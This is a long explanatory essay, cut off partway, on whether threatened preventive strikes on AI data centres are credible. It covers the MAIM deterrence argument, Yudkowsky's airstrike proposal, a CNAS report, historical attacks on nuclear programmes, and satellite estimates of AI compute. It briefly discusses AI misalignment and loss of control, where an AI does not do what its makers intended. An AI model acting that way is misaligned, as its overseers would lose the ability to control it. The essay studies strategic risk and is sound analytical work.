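# Whether threats of pre-emptive strikes on AI facilities are credible, given how little outsiders can see of AI research

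## What is being threatened, and who has proposed it?

American and Chinese companies are competing to build more capable artificial intelligence (AI), and some people who study war expect the competition to end in an attack. They reason that a state far enough ahead in AI could dominate all the others. Its rivals, knowing this, would attack its AI facilities before it got there, or at least threaten to, hoping that the threat alone would hold it back. Whether such a threat is credible depends on what a strike would achieve, what the attacker could lose, and how well one state can judge another's research when most of that research is software inside a closed building.

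Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches humans across a wide range of tasks. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds humans in nearly all cognitive tasks. Writers define AGI differently, so a threat to attack "if China is about to get AGI" is unclear unless whoever makes it defines AGI clearly.

### Prevention, credibility and deterrence

A pre-emptive attack hits an enemy that the attacker believes is about to strike, while a preventive attack hits a rival that isn't about to strike, to stop it from becoming more dangerous later. Israel's attack on Egyptian airfields in June 1967 is the usual example of pre-emption, though historians still argue over whether Egypt meant to attack. The American invasion of Iraq in 2003 was preventive, but the Bush administration's 2002 National Security Strategy had called this kind of action "preemptive", which blurred the distinction.

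Most proposed strikes on AI facilities are preventive, whatever their supporters or critics call them. They are motivated by fear of what the owner of a half-trained model could do with the finished system in a year or two, rather than by an imminent attack. The distinction matters legally because most international lawyers accept some right to forestall an imminent attack but reject a general right to start preventive wars.

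A threat is credible when its target believes that the threatener will carry it out if the target crosses a stated limit, or red line. Because credibility depends on what the target believes, even a bluff can be credible. To be believed, the threatener must appear able to do the damage and willing to accept the consequences, and it must be able to tell when the target has crossed the line. The target must also believe that it will be safe if it stays behind the line, because a state that expects an attack whatever it does has no reason to hold back.

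Deterrence by punishment discourages an act by threatening retaliation, as when a country threatens to destroy an invader's cities. Deterrence by denial works by convincing the attacker that the act would fail, for example because the invading army couldn't get past the mountains. Proposals about AI mix the two, so it helps to ask which one each proposal relies on.

Developers make a frontier model (one of the most capable of its day) by running an enormous computation, called a training run, on specialised chips. Tens or hundreds of thousands of these chips sit together in data centres, the largest of which draw as much electricity as a city. Over weeks or months, the training run adjusts billions of numbers, called the model weights, until the model performs well. Anyone with the weights can copy them and store them far from the site that produced them, and with enough chips can also run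 the finished model, which engineers call inference. An attacker might target the chips, the training run or the weights, and would use very different means for each. A kinetic attack is physical destruction with missiles, bombs or drones, as opposed to a cyberattack or covert sabotage.

### The MAIM argument

The best-known version of the threat comes from *Superintelligence Strategy*, which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published in March 2025. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit. Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang at the time headed Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers. They called their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction (MAD). Under MAIM, any state that makes an aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI will meet with "preventive" sabotage from its rivals.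 Since every state expects this, none makes the bid.

The argument's first premise is that a state with a monopoly on superintelligence could reshape the world on its own terms. It might invent weapons its rivals could not defend against, perhaps including a way to neutralise their nuclear forces, and its lead might then be permanent. Versions of this premise were already circulating in Washington. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 was followed by growing acceptance in American policy circles that AGI was close, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever got there first would hold a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning lasting dominance.

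If that is right, a rival has a reason to act whether or not the leading project can control its superintelligence. The rival would be at the leader's mercy if the leader keeps control, and may perish along with everyone else if it doesn't. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* puts the same reasoning more plainly, describing a nation on the verge of superintelligence as an emergency for its rivals, who might threaten sabotage "rather than cede power".

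Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's main danger sign is what they call an intelligence recursion, meaning fully autonomous AI research in which AI systems build their successors. Even a tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into a year, so a rival that waited for proof might find it was too late to act.

"Superintelligence Strategy" also responds to a concrete proposal. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to acquire AGI its top recommendation. The paper argues that this plan wrongly assumes China would not intervene, because a rival would probably sabotage a huge, visible American project to win the race outright.

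The sabotage could take several forms, which they arrange as a ladder of escalation:

- espionage, to learn what the rival's project is doing;
- covert sabotage, in which insiders or hackers quietly spoil the work, so that the model disappoints and its makers may not know why;
- open cyberattacks, which disrupt a data centre in a way the victim can plainly see;
- kinetic attacks on data centres;
- wider hostilities, including threats against things that have nothing to do with AI.

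MAIM's proponents include bombing as an option, but they think kinetic attacks will probably be unnecessary, mostly because they consider quieter sabotage easy. A passage quoted under *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, an Alignment Forum post about artificial superintelligence (ASI), describes some leaders contemplating strikes because they saw a greater danger in letting one actor "risk dominating or destroying the world". The threat of strikes matters even if nobody ever carries one out. If a state learns to withstand hacking and catch spies, only the threat of missile strikes remains, and a rival's belief in MAIM then depends on whether it believes that threat.

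Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang claim that the AI superpowers are already in a state of MAIM. They also advise them to maintain it and make it more stable, for instance by spelling out the ladder in advance and opening projects to some inspection. The claim and the advice are easy to confuse, but one could accept either without the other. A commenter on the Alignment Forum post praised the document's candour about strikes but complained that the three kept presenting things they wanted to happen as "inevitable to happen", which looked to the commenter like an attempt at a self-fulfilling prophecy.

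That complaint seems fair to me­thods of argument of this kind generally, because deterrence really can be self-fulfilling.

If enough officials in Washington and Beijing come to expect sabotage, they will plan around it, and the expectation will become true. But the claim that MAIM is already in force needs more support than it has been given. MAIM is in force only if rivals are able and willing to sabotage a project, and each side expects this and holds back because of it. The ease of sabotage is evidence only of ability. American and Chinese developers have kept building bigger systems since March 2025. This doesn't refute MAIM, because perhaps nobody has yet come near the point that would provoke sabotage, but it gives no sign that anyone is holding back.

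### How MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence

The similarity between the names MAIM and MAD can mislead, because the two threats work differently. MAD is deterrence by punishment. Its long-standing weakness is that retaliation brings nobody back once the missiles have landed, so the victim may have little reason to retaliate. MAIM is closer to deterrence by denial. The threat is to stop the project, and a state that carries it out gets something it wants, a rival without superintelligence. In that one respect, a MAIM threat is easier to believe than a nuclear one.

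In other respects MAIM is harder than MAD. A nuclear power retaliates after an attack that nobody could miss. Under MAIM the attacker has to strike first, based on a judgement about where a rival's research is heading, and then face that rival with its armed forces intact. MAD also deterred the superpowers only from using nuclear weapons, whereas MAIM is supposed to deter a state from acquiring the technology at all. The closer precedent is probably the few attacks states have made on each other's nuclear programmes.

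It is also odd that MAIM relies on AI projects that can't survive a first strike, when Cold War stability relied on forces that could. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) draw the opposite lesson from the Cold War in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, written for RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US government. They share the fear of an all-out race in which each side expects the winner to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage, but they propose making the AI ecosystem more resilient to deter conflict without disrupting American progress.

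That too is deterrence by denial, but it denies success to the attacker, whereas MAIM denies it to a state racing for AI dominance. The two strategies conflict, because any step that helps an American data centre survive an attack also weakens China's threat to disable it, and therefore the restraint that MAIM is meant to place on the United States. The two camps disagree about whether vulnerable AI projects make the world safer, largely because they differ on how likely a runaway monopoly is.

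### Yudkowsky's treaty

In March 2023, two years before MAIM, Eliezer Yudkowsky made a proposal that people often lump together with it. Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote in TIME that if anyone built a superhuman AI under present conditions, everyone on Earth would probably die. He called for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. He said participating countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, and should fear a breach of the moratorium more than a shooting war. He accepted that this meant running some risk of nuclear war.

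Yudkowsky's proposal would use bombing to enforce a rule that also binds the enforcers, who would have given up pursuing superintelligence themselves. A state that bombs under MAIM, by contrast, may keep its own AI research, so its target has every reason to suspect that it wants superintelligence for itself. Yudkowsky's condition for a strike is also simpler, at least on paper, because someone has to establish only that a forbidden computing cluster exists, rather than judge how close the researchers using it are to superintelligence.

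His proposal instead needs a treaty that does not exist and a belief, which few governments have professed, that the machine will kill everybody. The risk of a nuclear exchange may be worth taking for a leader who is sure of this, but it plainly isn't for one who thinks the danger speculative. The threat would be believable to the extent that its target thought the enforcers were sure.

### The CNAS report

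The most discussed recent contribution is *Superpowers and AGI*, published on 27 August 2026 by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The report's lead author, Jacob Stokes, worked on national security for Joe Biden when Biden was vice-president. Stokes asks what the United States and China would do if AGI existed or was imminent. He makes no forecast about AGI.

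He is a good deal cooler about the prize than Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang. Getting AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, in his view, because a state would still have to turn the technology into wealth, power and influence, at a cost that compared well with other ways of doing the same thing, and sometimes that would not work. He describes five routes by which AGI might shift the balance:

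- faster economic growth and greater productive capacity;
- influence over the global information environment;
- new military capabilities;
- large-scale misalignment or loss of control, where the AI does not do what its makers intended;
- political effects further downstream.

He also doubts that China is racing for AGI as the MAIM argument supposes. AGI is moving up Beijing's priorities, but it does not guide Chinese AI work as it does Silicon Valley's, and it may never do so. Both points weaken the case for an early strike. If the advantage builds slowly, a rival has time to catch up or adapt, and if China is mainly pursuing other goals, there may be no Chinese bid for dominance to stop.

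Stokes divides the choices governments would face into four phases: both states are pursuing AGI, one is on the cusp of it, only one has it, and both have it. He warns that the phases may blur if AGI arrives gradually or out of sight. Attacking a state on the cusp of AGI would be preventive in the ordinary sense, but attacking one that already had it would be stranger, since the target could use the system to defend itself.

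The mildest option Stokes considers for a state that has fallen behind is diplomacy with China and with allies. The next is theft. He wants Washington to prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first. According to a news report excerpted on the blog *Quick Luddite Notes*, he argues that China's own alleged record of stealing American intellectual property would justify this "legally and normatively". The third option is sabotage, by physical infiltration or cyberattack. Stokes thinks cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation. His reason, according to *Съветник на Обама* ("Obama's adviser") on the Bulgarian news site Dir.bg, is that states already half accept them as normal practice below the threshold of war. The most extreme option is a kinetic attack, which he says would be "most dangerous and carry the most escalation risk". He says bombing would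 cross a threshold that the United States and China have never crossed.

This led to headlines like TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, which presented the last item on a list of options as a recommendation. None of the nine recommendations in the report's executive summary is to bomb anything. The relevant one is to hold a scenario exercise on "when and how the United States might intervene" against a Chinese AGI effort. The players in such an exercise could decide that intervention would be a disaster.

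RAND has already run exercises on related questions. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes some in which participants faced an invented crisis that was also a sign of progress towards transformative AI, and worked through its implications with someone playing the National Security Advisor. Such exercises show what officials would want to know and where they would disagree, without committing anyone to anything.

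Still, at an online event on the report, Stokes urged the Pentagon, the National Security Agency and other agencies to start considering how much they would need to know before such measures could be justified, according to the Azernews article *Former Obama-era official urges US to prepare extreme measures*. They would also have to work out which facilities to attack and with what, while weighing the risk of a general war. This is contingency planning for a strike. It falls well short of advocating one, but a Chinese planner who read about it would have some reason to take the possibility more seriously than before.

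William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, a Washington watchdog group, considered it the height of recklessness to attack data centres over how China "might or might not" use them in the future. His objection applies to preventive attack in general and would hold even if the intelligence were good.

### What governments have said

A think tank can't threaten anyone, because it has no weapons and its reports don't bind the government's future decisions. The same is true of three authors with a strategy paper or an essayist in a magazine. In a December 2025 commentary, CNAS (2025) described an American debate among commentators, with positions ranging from an AGI "Manhattan Project" to "military preemption". It urged humility on all sides because no one knows whether AGI is even possible.

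The US government has instead tried to slow China's AI without attacking it, by restricting China's access to advanced chips and the technology for making them. The congressional commission's main proposal was for a race. When Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026, they discussed AI and, as CNAS notes, told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks.

Nobody in this debate cites a case where either government threatened to strike the other's AI facilities or named a level of AI capability that would bring an attack. This is weak evidence about private warnings and secret war plans, which outsiders would not expect to see, but better evidence about declared policy, because some participants had every reason to cite an official threat if they knew of one. *Military strikes on China's data centers?*, an indignant commentary in the Chinese state newspaper Global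 Times, set out to show how close CNAS stands to official Washington. It pointed to the careers of Stokes and of Kurt Campbell, a CNAS founder who later coordinated Indo-Pacific policy at the White House, and raised the fear that such ideas "could later pass through the revolving door into official policy", but it cited no official threat. Stokes's plea for agencies to *begin* assessing what they would need also suggests that he knew of no settled doctrine.

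One government, Iran's, has openly threatened the owners of data centres, and it did so during a war. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026, Iranian missiles and drones struck three Amazon Web Services data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, according to *Data Center Warfare*, and a later attack damaged an Oracle data centre in Dubai. Iran then declared eighteen large technology companies, including Microsoft and Meta, to be legitimate military targets. The threat was easy to believe because Iran had just hit several such buildings. But the sites served banks and payment platforms, and Iran was retaliating for an attack on its own territory. It was not trying to prevent an AI programme, so it did not have to judge how far anyone's research had got.

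## What does the record of attacks on nuclear programmes show?

As far as anyone outside government knows, no state has bombed another to hold back its AI research. The nearest evidence comes from nuclear programmes. Since the Second World War, leaders have repeatedly had to decide, with incomplete intelligence, whether to attack a rival that seemed close to building a nuclear weapon. In *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann counts more than a dozen occasions since 1941 on which states targeted nuclear facilities or materials in countries without nuclear weapons. He was writing before the recent strikes on Iran, so the total is now higher.

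Most of these attacks took place during wars that started for other reasons. From 1942 the British and their allies sent commandos and bombers against a plant in German-occupied Norway that made heavy water, which some reactors need. Iran bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1980, days after Iraq invaded, and did little damage. Iraq later bombed Iran's unfinished power station at Bushehr several times. A government already at war risks little extra by adding a reactor to its targets, so these cases are poor evidence of whether a state would start a war over a research programme. Countries that were at peace, or close to it, provide better evidence, and their leaders usually decided not to attack.

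### Attacks that leaders considered and rejected

The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949. It knew that the Soviet Union was working on a bomb, but not how far the work had got. On 20 September 1949, three weeks after the first Soviet test, the CIA still thought mid-1953 was the most probable date for the first Soviet weapon. Some American officers and officials wanted a war while their country was ahead, and in August 1950 the Navy Secretary, Francis Matthews, publicly called for one. The Truman administration disowned him. In those years the United States had few bombs, and the Red Army could probably have overrun Western Europe in response. Many American leaders also thought an unprovoked attack was wrong. Calls for a strike continued into the 1950s, by which time the Soviet Union could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

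Historians know much more about the American debate over China's bomb, which Burr and Richelson (2000) reconstructed in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* from declassified documents. McGeorge Bundy, John F. Kennedy's national security adviser, said Kennedy thought a nuclear-armed China would be "intolerable". An arms control official recalled Kennedy musing that an "anonymous airplane" might take out the Chinese plants.

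American analysts had satellite and spy-plane photographs of some of those plants, but they misread them. They assumed that China would make its first bomb from plutonium, as the other nuclear powers had, so they concentrated on a site at Baotou that they took for a plutonium reactor. China was instead enriching uranium at Lanzhou. The United States first obtained photographs of Lanzhou in 1959, but in 1964 a State Department planner still called the plant "incomplete and possibly incompleteable", although it had produced its first satisfactory bomb material that January. A raid on Baotou alone, which officials discussed, would have left Lanzhou running.

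In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff sent the Pentagon a list of ways to put pressure on China, from propaganda to a tactical nuclear weapon. Curtis LeMay, a hawkish general, wrote in the covering memo that overt force was "unrealistic". He expected retaliation and escalation, and saw no guarantee that China would keep to a test ban signed under duress. The Chiefs thought Soviet co-operation might determine whether the pressure led to escalation or made China back down quickly. Kennedy therefore had his envoy Averell Harriman sound out Nikita Khrushchev in Moscow that July. Khrushchev wasn't interested, and said that China would become "more restrained" once it had the bomb.

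The planning continued without the Soviets. Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's leader, proposed a commando raid, and Kennedy asked him whether 300 to 500 men could fly as far as Baotou without being shot down. By December the Chiefs had planned a conventional air attack, but it needed so many sorties that they suggested looking at a nuclear attack on the same sites instead.

In April 1964 Robert Johnson, the planner who had written off Lanzhou, became the first civilian official to analyse the idea in detail. He had argued in 1963 that a Chinese bomb would not change the real balance of power in Asia, since American forces could devastate China and China could not do the same to the United States. He now wrote that the United States might not know about all the relevant sites, and that a successful raid would delay the Chinese programme by perhaps four or five years. He thought China would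 probably rebuild underground, with better air defences, and might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases in the region.

On 15 September 1964, Lyndon Johnson's advisers decided that it was better to let China test than to take "unprovoked unilateral U.S. military action", and the president agreed. McGeorge Bundy approached the Soviet ambassador once more, without success. China exploded its first device on 16 October. In late August, CIA analysts had studied satellite photographs of the test tower but predicted that China would not test before 1965, because they thought it was short of plutonium.

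Poor intelligence was only one of several reasons for restraint. Burr and Richelson think the Soviet refusal effectively settled the matter, and Johnson was also running as the peace candidate in an election only weeks away. The argument that a Chinese bomb would be tolerable probably mattered a good deal too. After reading it, Robert Komer of the National Security Council staff told Bundy that there would be "less incentive for us" to attack. Burr and Richelson conclude that an attack would have done far more harm than good.

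The Americans also considered a public threat. In early September 1964 William Bundy, McGeorge's brother and an assistant secretary of state, suggested that the Secretary of State hint at preventive action in a speech. Robert Johnson objected that a warning would help China foil an attack and justify building the bomb. Anyone who hopes to deter AI research by threatening strikes faces the same difficulty, because a government that means to strike has good reasons to keep quiet.

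The Soviet Union did threaten China in 1969. That March, Soviet and Chinese troops fought over an island in the Ussuri River. In August a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official how the United States would react to an attack on China's nuclear sites. China had a small nuclear arsenal and an enormous army by then, so an attack would have risked both nuclear retaliation and a long land war. The Soviet Union didn't attack, and Burr and Richelson leave open whether it ever intended to.

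The Chinese leadership took the danger seriously enough to disperse from Beijing that October and to open border talks it had been resisting. So a nuclear-armed state at least half believed a threat against its nuclear programme. But the Soviets got only those talks. China kept its weapons and had tested two more that September.

Other governments have come close to attacking nuclear sites. Indira Gandhi approved a strike on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta in the 1980s, according to Fuhrmann, but India called it off at the last minute, partly because it feared international condemnation. In 1994 the Clinton administration considered bombing North Korea's reactor site. William Perry, then Secretary of Defense, later said the administration had been "prepared to risk a war". But it feared the war would be very bloody and made a deal instead. The deal eventually collapsed, and North Korea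 tested a bomb in 2006.

### Osirak and the Syrian reactor

Supporters of preventive strikes most often cite Israel's attack on Osirak in June 1981. France had supplied the reactor openly and international inspectors had access to it, so Israel knew where it was and who had built it, but could not know whether Saddam Hussein would use it to make plutonium for a bomb. Prime Minister Menachem Begin was sure that he would, and said afterwards that the attack had averted "another Holocaust". Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor before it had started up, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. The UN Security Council condemned Israel. Iraq, then at war with Iran, did not retaliate.

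Analysts still disagree about whether the raid on the Osirak reactor delayed an Iraqi bomb. Its defenders point out that Iraq lost the centrepiece of its programme and never got another reactor like it. Sceptics reply that the reactor was badly suited to making plutonium for weapons, and that France would probably have cut off the fuel if Iraq had cheated.

Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak*, published thirty years after the raid, uses new Iraqi sources to argue that the attack forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route, but also set off a covert weapons programme that had not existed before. That programme was grossly inefficient, but a decade later it had still brought Iraq to the threshold of a bomb. *Operation Opera Redux*, from West Point's Modern War Institute, reports that Saddam responded to the raid by committing to a tenfold increase in scientists and money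 at Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear centre. It uses the political scientist Scott Silverstone's term "preventive war paradox" to describe an attack that succeeds militarily but leaves the attacker less secure in the long run.

Nobody can know what Saddam would have done with an intact reactor, but Braut-Hegghammer's account is hard to reconcile with the claim that the raid simply worked. The 1991 Gulf War stopped Iraq's programme. Iraq brought on that war by invading Kuwait, which Israel could not have foreseen in 1981. The raid had also led Iraq to hide the programme. Fuhrmann notes that American bombers missed some Iraqi nuclear plants in 1991 because the United States didn't know they existed or where they were.

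The Syrian case went much better for the attacker. In 2007 Israel found a reactor that Syria was secretly building at al Kibar with North Korean help, and Prime Minister Ehud Olmert asked George W. Bush to bomb it. Bush had no doubt that the air force could do it, but he feared "severe blowback" from an unannounced attack on a sovereign country. His intelligence agencies were confident that the building was a reactor but could not confirm that Syria had a weapons programme. Israel bombed the site itself that September, before the reactor was working. It then said nothing in public about the attack for more than ten years, which made it easier for Syria not to retaliate. Syria bulldozed the ruins, and few foreign leaders complained.

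Israel and the United States had seen much the same evidence about al Kibar, but only Israel chose to attack. This was mostly because Israel felt more threatened by a Syrian bomb and cared less about the diplomatic consequences.

### Iraq in 2003

After the Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq's nuclear programme had been far larger than Western intelligence had realised. This false negative made a strong impression on analysts, and in the following years they tended to treat gaps in the evidence as signs that Iraq was hiding something.

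In October 2002, American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Much of their argument rested on a purchase of aluminium tubes, which the CIA thought were for centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium. Experts at the Energy Department thought the tubes were for ordinary rockets, and the State Department's analysts found the whole case unconvincing. UN inspectors returned to Iraq that November, and by March 2003 they had found no sign of a revived programme.

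The United States and Britain invaded that month anyway. They feared Iraqi chemical weapons enough to give their soldiers protective suits, but they never doubted that they would win. In 2004 an American-led search team reported that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991. The Bush administration had other reasons for wanting Saddam gone, so a better estimate might not have prevented the war. But the false positive (judging a harmless programme dangerous) did a great deal to win support for the war, and the war and its aftermath killed more than a hundred thousand Iraqis.

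Officials had dissented openly within the government, and inspectors were on the ground. An attacker targeting an AI programme would have no inspectors there and no physical evidence as tangible as a shipment of tubes to argue over.

### Iran: a computer worm and two bombing campaigns

Attackers have tried both covert sabotage and open bombing against Iran. Stuxnet, a computer worm that security researchers discovered in 2010, made centrifuges at the Natanz enrichment plant spin at damaging speeds while the operators' screens showed normal readings. It probably destroyed about a thousand of them. The United States and Israel are widely believed to have built it, though neither has admitted it. The sabotage did not lead to a war, and American officials later blamed Iran for cyberattacks on American banks, a fairly mild form of revenge. But Iran replaced the broken machines within months and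 went on expanding the plant. Sabotage of this kind is also difficult, because writing the worm required very detailed knowledge of the equipment at Natanz.

Iran's attackers knew far more about its nuclear material than about its intentions. By 2025 inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, had estimated that Iran's stock included 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, a short technical step from the 90 per cent that weapons need. According to Associated Press' *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (2026), the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, thought this could be enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran decided to build them. American intelligence had said in March 2025 that Iran had not made that decision.

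Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined in nine days later. Fuhrmann had warned years earlier that Iran might respond to an attack by closing the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the world's oil passes. Iran left the strait open but fired missiles at Israel and at an American base in Qatar, and the fighting stopped after twelve days. According to a leaked early assessment from the Pentagon's intelligence agency, the strikes delayed Iran's programme by a few months. In July the Pentagon's spokesman said the delay was up to two years.

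The bombing campaign destroyed or badly damaged Iran's known working enrichment plants, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). But the day before the bombing began, Iran had told the IAEA about another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but the bombing started before they could. Seventeen months later, in November 2026, the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held any nuclear material. Diplomats have said they believe it is in a tunnel network that was also a target.

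Iran has not let inspectors back into any of the sites bombed in 2025. In February 2026, the Associated Press reported that the International Atomic Energy Agency could give no information about the size, composition or whereabouts of Iran's enriched uranium. The agency was relying instead on commercial satellite images, which showed vehicles coming and going at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels. The images also showed activity at the main enrichment sites, Natanz and Fordow, but the agency could not confirm what anyone was doing there.

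The United States and Israel attacked again before the end of that month. American and Iranian negotiators had met in Geneva on 26 February for their third round of talks that year, while an American fleet gathered in the region. After the 2025 war Iran had every reason to believe the threat, but it had not agreed to the deal the United States wanted. Israel had also started the 2025 war while American and Iranian negotiators were still meeting. Iran could reasonably doubt that concessions would keep it safe, so it had little reason to make them.

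It is hard to say how much the second campaign added to the nuclear damage, and Reuters' November account of the IAEA's findings attributes the wrecked plants to the first. Grossi said in April that most of the highly enriched uranium was probably still at Isfahan, which had suffered less damage than other sites, according to Israel National News' *IAEA chief* (2026). *IAEA has been unable to inspect Iran's nuclear facilities hit in war* (Associated Press, 2026) describes a confidential report from that June in which the agency said it was "unable to discharge its safeguards responsibilities". Weiss (2026) notes in *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile after losing access* that the agency's governing board referred Iran to the UN Security Council in September.

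Iran has lost most of its known capacity to enrich uranium, but the outside world has also lost track of the uranium Iran had already enriched. That material matters most if Iran decides to build a bomb quickly. Iraq's programme also became harder to see after Osirak. *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a policy brief from Harvard's Belfer Center, warns that attacks can drive a programme underground and give the attacker a false sense of security. A state that bombed an AI project would have to expect the same effects, and it would probably have known less about the project to begin with.

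### When states attack

Individual cases can support almost any lesson, so Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, looked for statistical patterns. They collected every case they could find from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a state without nuclear weapons. Serious consideration included asking another country to help with an attack, and cabinet-level officials arguing for one in private. Kennedy's approach to Khrushchev therefore counts, although no attack followed.

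Fuhrmann and Kreps found that states are more likely to attack, or consider attacking, when three things are true:

- the two countries have fought each other before;
- the country with the nuclear programme is highly autocratic;
- the two have divergent foreign policy interests.

They read all three as signs that a state feels highly threatened by the other state's bomb. More surprisingly, they found that the prospect of military retaliation did not deter states, and that fear of international condemnation made no apparent difference. Governments that felt threatened enough were willing to accept serious consequences.

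A second team reran the original code on the original data in 2020. According to FORRT's *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, the team got the same estimate for previous violent conflict, a coefficient of 2.845 with a standard error of about 1.006. Chance alone is unlikely to produce an estimate that far from zero. The rerun confirms that Fuhrmann and Kreps calculated the result correctly, but it didn't test whether they coded each case correctly or considered every explanation.

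There are two problems with using the result about retaliation to argue that threats against AI facilities are credible. The first is that the analysis counts discussions of attacks together with actual attacks. Fear of retaliation might not stop a president from asking for options but still stop him from choosing one. Fuhrmann's own survey of the cases suggests this, since he gives the expected military consequences as part of the reason why the United States did not bomb China or North Korea.

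The second problem is more serious for AI. Fuhrmann and Kreps left out targets that already had nuclear weapons. The prospect of retaliation deterred no one in their data, but none of those targets could have quickly destroyed the attacker's cities.

### Targets that already have the bomb

All the successful peacetime attacks were on countries without nuclear weapons. The obvious explanation is that nuclear weapons protect the countries that have them. Kenneth Waltz, the best-known academic optimist about the spread of nuclear weapons, wrote that preventive strikes on states that have them, or may have them, are "hard to imagine".

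Fuhrmann's list includes several counterexamples in which governments did consider such attacks. The Soviet Union considered striking China in 1969. Libya wanted to bomb Dimona, Israel's main nuclear site, in revenge for Osirak, but neither Iraq nor the Soviet Union would help. Pakistani officials considered attacking Indian nuclear installations in 1984, ten years after India's first nuclear test. Iraq went further and fired Scud missiles at Dimona in 1991, though it was already under heavy attack by an American-led coalition and the missiles landed nowhere near the site.

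Timing could also explain this pattern. States usually bomb a nuclear programme to prevent a rival from getting its first bomb. Once the rival has one, they lose that reason to attack, whether or not they fear retaliation. The pattern would therefore look much the same even if nuclear weapons deterred nobody. AI differs because a nuclear-armed state can still be years away from superintelligence, so its rivals would have both a reason to attack and a reason to fear retaliation. None of the completed attacks shows which would outweigh the other.

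There is no recorded case of a state bombing the nuclear programme of a nuclear-armed rival in peacetime. The closest test of whether a state would do so was probably in 1969, when the Soviet Union had a reason to attack China's small arsenal before it grew but did not. It is unclear how much that arsenal deterred the Soviet Union, because China's conventional forces and American disapproval also weighed against an attack.

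### From reactors to AI

There are very few useful cases, with little variety among the attackers. Israel carried out the raids on Osirak and al Kibar and took part in both campaigns against Iran. The United States led the limited strikes on Iraq in the 1990s, when it was already policing that country after the Gulf War, and the 2003 invasion. So the record mostly concerns one small state that believed its survival was at stake, and its superpower ally, attacking much weaker opponents.

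Under MAIM, the weaker side often has to attack, because the country ahead in AI is likely to be a major military power too. In the nuclear cases, established powers attacked newcomers. The closest peacetime case of a laggard attacking a leader is Libya, which hoped to bomb Dimona but never did. According to Fuhrmann, Egypt also had plans to destroy Dimona during the 1967 crisis but did not carry them out.

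Fuhrmann and Kreps's three conditions fit an American attack on China better than a Chinese attack on the United States. The two countries fought each other in Korea and their interests clearly diverge, but only China is an autocracy. All three conditions also held in 1963, when the United States drew up plans to attack China's nuclear sites but did not carry them out. On this evidence, one should expect Washington to study strikes on Chinese AI facilities if it becomes frightened enough, but not necessarily to order them. The CNAS report already recommends something close to such a study.

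A defender of MAIM could answer that superintelligence would bring a bigger advantage than the bomb did, and that leaders facing permanent subjugation would accept risks that Kennedy and Johnson would not. Fuhrmann and Kreps's emphasis on perceived threat and Begin's behaviour in 1981 give this some support. But Kennedy also thought the threat he faced was intolerable, and officials who examined it found it less serious than he had feared. China also had no nuclear weapons when Washington decided not to attack it in 1964. It now has several hundred and the United States has several thousand, so a strike by either country on the other would risk nuclear retaliation.

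## What can one state see of another's AI development?

The American analysts who misjudged the Lanzhou plant at least knew that a bomb needs plutonium or enriched uranium, and that only a few kinds of building can make either. AI research has no equivalent material. A state that wants to follow a rival's progress without the rival's co-operation can photograph its data centres, estimate its supply of chips and electricity, read its papers, test its released models, recruit its employees and break into its computers. Photographs and trade figures are good for finding large amounts of hardware, but a state will usually need a spy or a hacker to learn what a laboratory is doing with it.

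### Satellite images

Large AI data centres are easy to spot mainly because they produce so much heat. Almost all the electricity that goes into a chip comes out as heat, and the fans, chillers and cooling towers that remove it stand outdoors, where satellites can photograph them. An analyst can estimate a site's power from its cooling equipment, then use the power and the type of chip to estimate how much computing the site can do. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent, which ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* calculates by dividing a chip's peak speed by that of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip.

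The best public figures come from Epoch AI, a research institute that combines commercial satellite images with building permits and company statements. By late November 2026 it covered 96 sites with a combined capacity of 15.1 gigawatts. The largest by power, the Anthropic-Amazon site in New Carlisle, Indiana, draws 1,037 megawatts. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis draws 946 megawatts but can do more computing, about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI measures Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana at about 11 square kilometres.

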